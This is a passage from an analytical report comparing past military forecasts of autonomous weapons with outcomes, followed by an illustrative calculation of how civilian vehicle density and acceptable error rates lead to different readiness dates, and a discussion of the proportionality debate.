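| 2009 | The same plan, as described by Air & Space Forces Magazine | Automatic target engagement | 2015–2025 | Right about the range hit, if missiles count; no support for the crew standard; clearance and permission only for limited uses |
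| 2011 | Ministry of Defence | Software recognises difficult objects | 2020 or 2025 | A step towards the crew standard, and late; does not address the other events |
| 2011 | Ministry of Defence | Artificial intelligence | 2016–2026 | Depends on the definition; none of the four events follows from it |
| 2011 | Ministry of Defence | Independent attack on mobile targets with discrimination and proportionality | Not much before 2030 | Allows for an earlier range hit; crew standard not shown, so not contradicted; clearance implied; permission not predicted |
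| 2014 | Air force officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Machines make the decisions needed for full autonomy | 2015–2025 | Range hit achieved; crew standard not shown; clearance and permission not predicted |
| 2021 | Hetherington | Forces have autonomous munitions and aircraft with a human on the loop | Around 2035 | A recommendation that assumes clearance and permission; still open |

The forecasters were most accurate about when a system would score a hit on a test range, which is also the easiest standard to meet. Nobody in the table can yet claim to have met the crew standard, which the two forecasts of full or normal autonomy by 2025 required.

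All three forecast dates match the periods being planned for. The British date was 2030, the American plan ran to 2047, and Hetherington was writing for plans centred on 2035. An officer who must say what will happen within a planning period, and who expects a technology to be slow, will tend to put it near the end of that period. The three dates should therefore not count as independent estimates.

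### Why the same test results lead to different dates

Suppose everyone accepts the results of one trial. An aircraft searches 35 square kilometres, the area a launcher could reach in five minutes in open country. Its software recognises the launcher 90 percent of the time and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for it. Everyone also agrees that the error rate for civilian vehicles will halve every two years while the recognition rate for the launcher stays the same. This halving is invented for illustration.

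When false alarms are rare, the earlier search formulas simplify, and the chance of attacking a wrong vehicle is about 0.55 times the number of false alarms that a full sweep would produce. The 0.55 is the average share of the area that the aircraft covers. In the 90 percent of cases where the software would recognise the launcher, the aircraft covers half the area on average before reaching it. In the other 10 percent, it covers the whole area. The average is 0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55.

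To keep that chance below 1 percent, a full sweep must produce fewer than about 0.018 false alarms. With 70 civilian vehicles in the area, the software may mistake only one in about 3,800 for a launcher. Getting there from one in 100 takes a little over five halvings, or almost eleven years. The full formulas give these results for three places:

| Where the aircraft searches | Civilian vehicles in the area | Wrong attacks now | Years until below 5% | Years until below 1% |
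|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert (1 vehicle per 10 km²) | 3.5 | 2% | 0 | 2 |
| Countryside (2 per km²) | 70 | 30% | 6 | 11 |
| Edge of a town (20 per km²) | 700 | 87% | 12 | 17 |

Two people who agree on every figure about the software can thus disagree about when it will be ready. One who is thinking of a desert and would accept one wrong attack in 20 can say it is ready today, while one who is thinking of a town and would accept only one in 100 can say it will be ready in 2043. An air force that expects to fight in empty country and a charity that works in crowded cities can easily disagree in this way without either misreading the trial.

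Forecasters could settle part of this by specifying the environment they mean. The British planners did so in 2011, when they separated uncluttered surroundings from cities and coasts. Most other forecasts in the table do not specify an environment. The calculation also assumes the same 1 percent error rate in all three places, which favors the software because recognition networks usually do worse in places they were not trained on. A higher error rate in the town would make its dates even later.

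The acceptable error rate is harder to agree on, because it depends on what the machine would replace. A force that compared the machine with its present crews might accept 5 percent, while one that compared it with better-equipped crews might insist on 1 percent and wait years longer. Where jamming prevents any crew from controlling the aircraft, a commander might accept a higher rate than either. Some people would reject all these comparisons. They would not accept a machine that was only as accurate as a person, because they hold that a death caused by an unsupervised machine is worse than the same death caused by a person.

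The table counts only attacks on the wrong vehicle and leaves out proportionality. Schmitt, Thurnher and Zając think commanders can set an acceptable level of harm in advance, so the machine would only have to count bystanders and compare the number with that limit. On that view, the date depends on recognition software, which engineers can test. The British planners expected the machine to judge proportionality itself, so their date depended on a breakthrough that nobody knew how to predict. If Human Rights Watch is right that no program can reproduce that judgement, better trial results do not bring the date closer.

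Trials in which crews and software assess the same vehicles in unfamiliar towns could considerably narrow the first two disagreements. They would not settle whether a limit set days before an attack still counts as a judgement about the people who are next to the launcher when it is struck.
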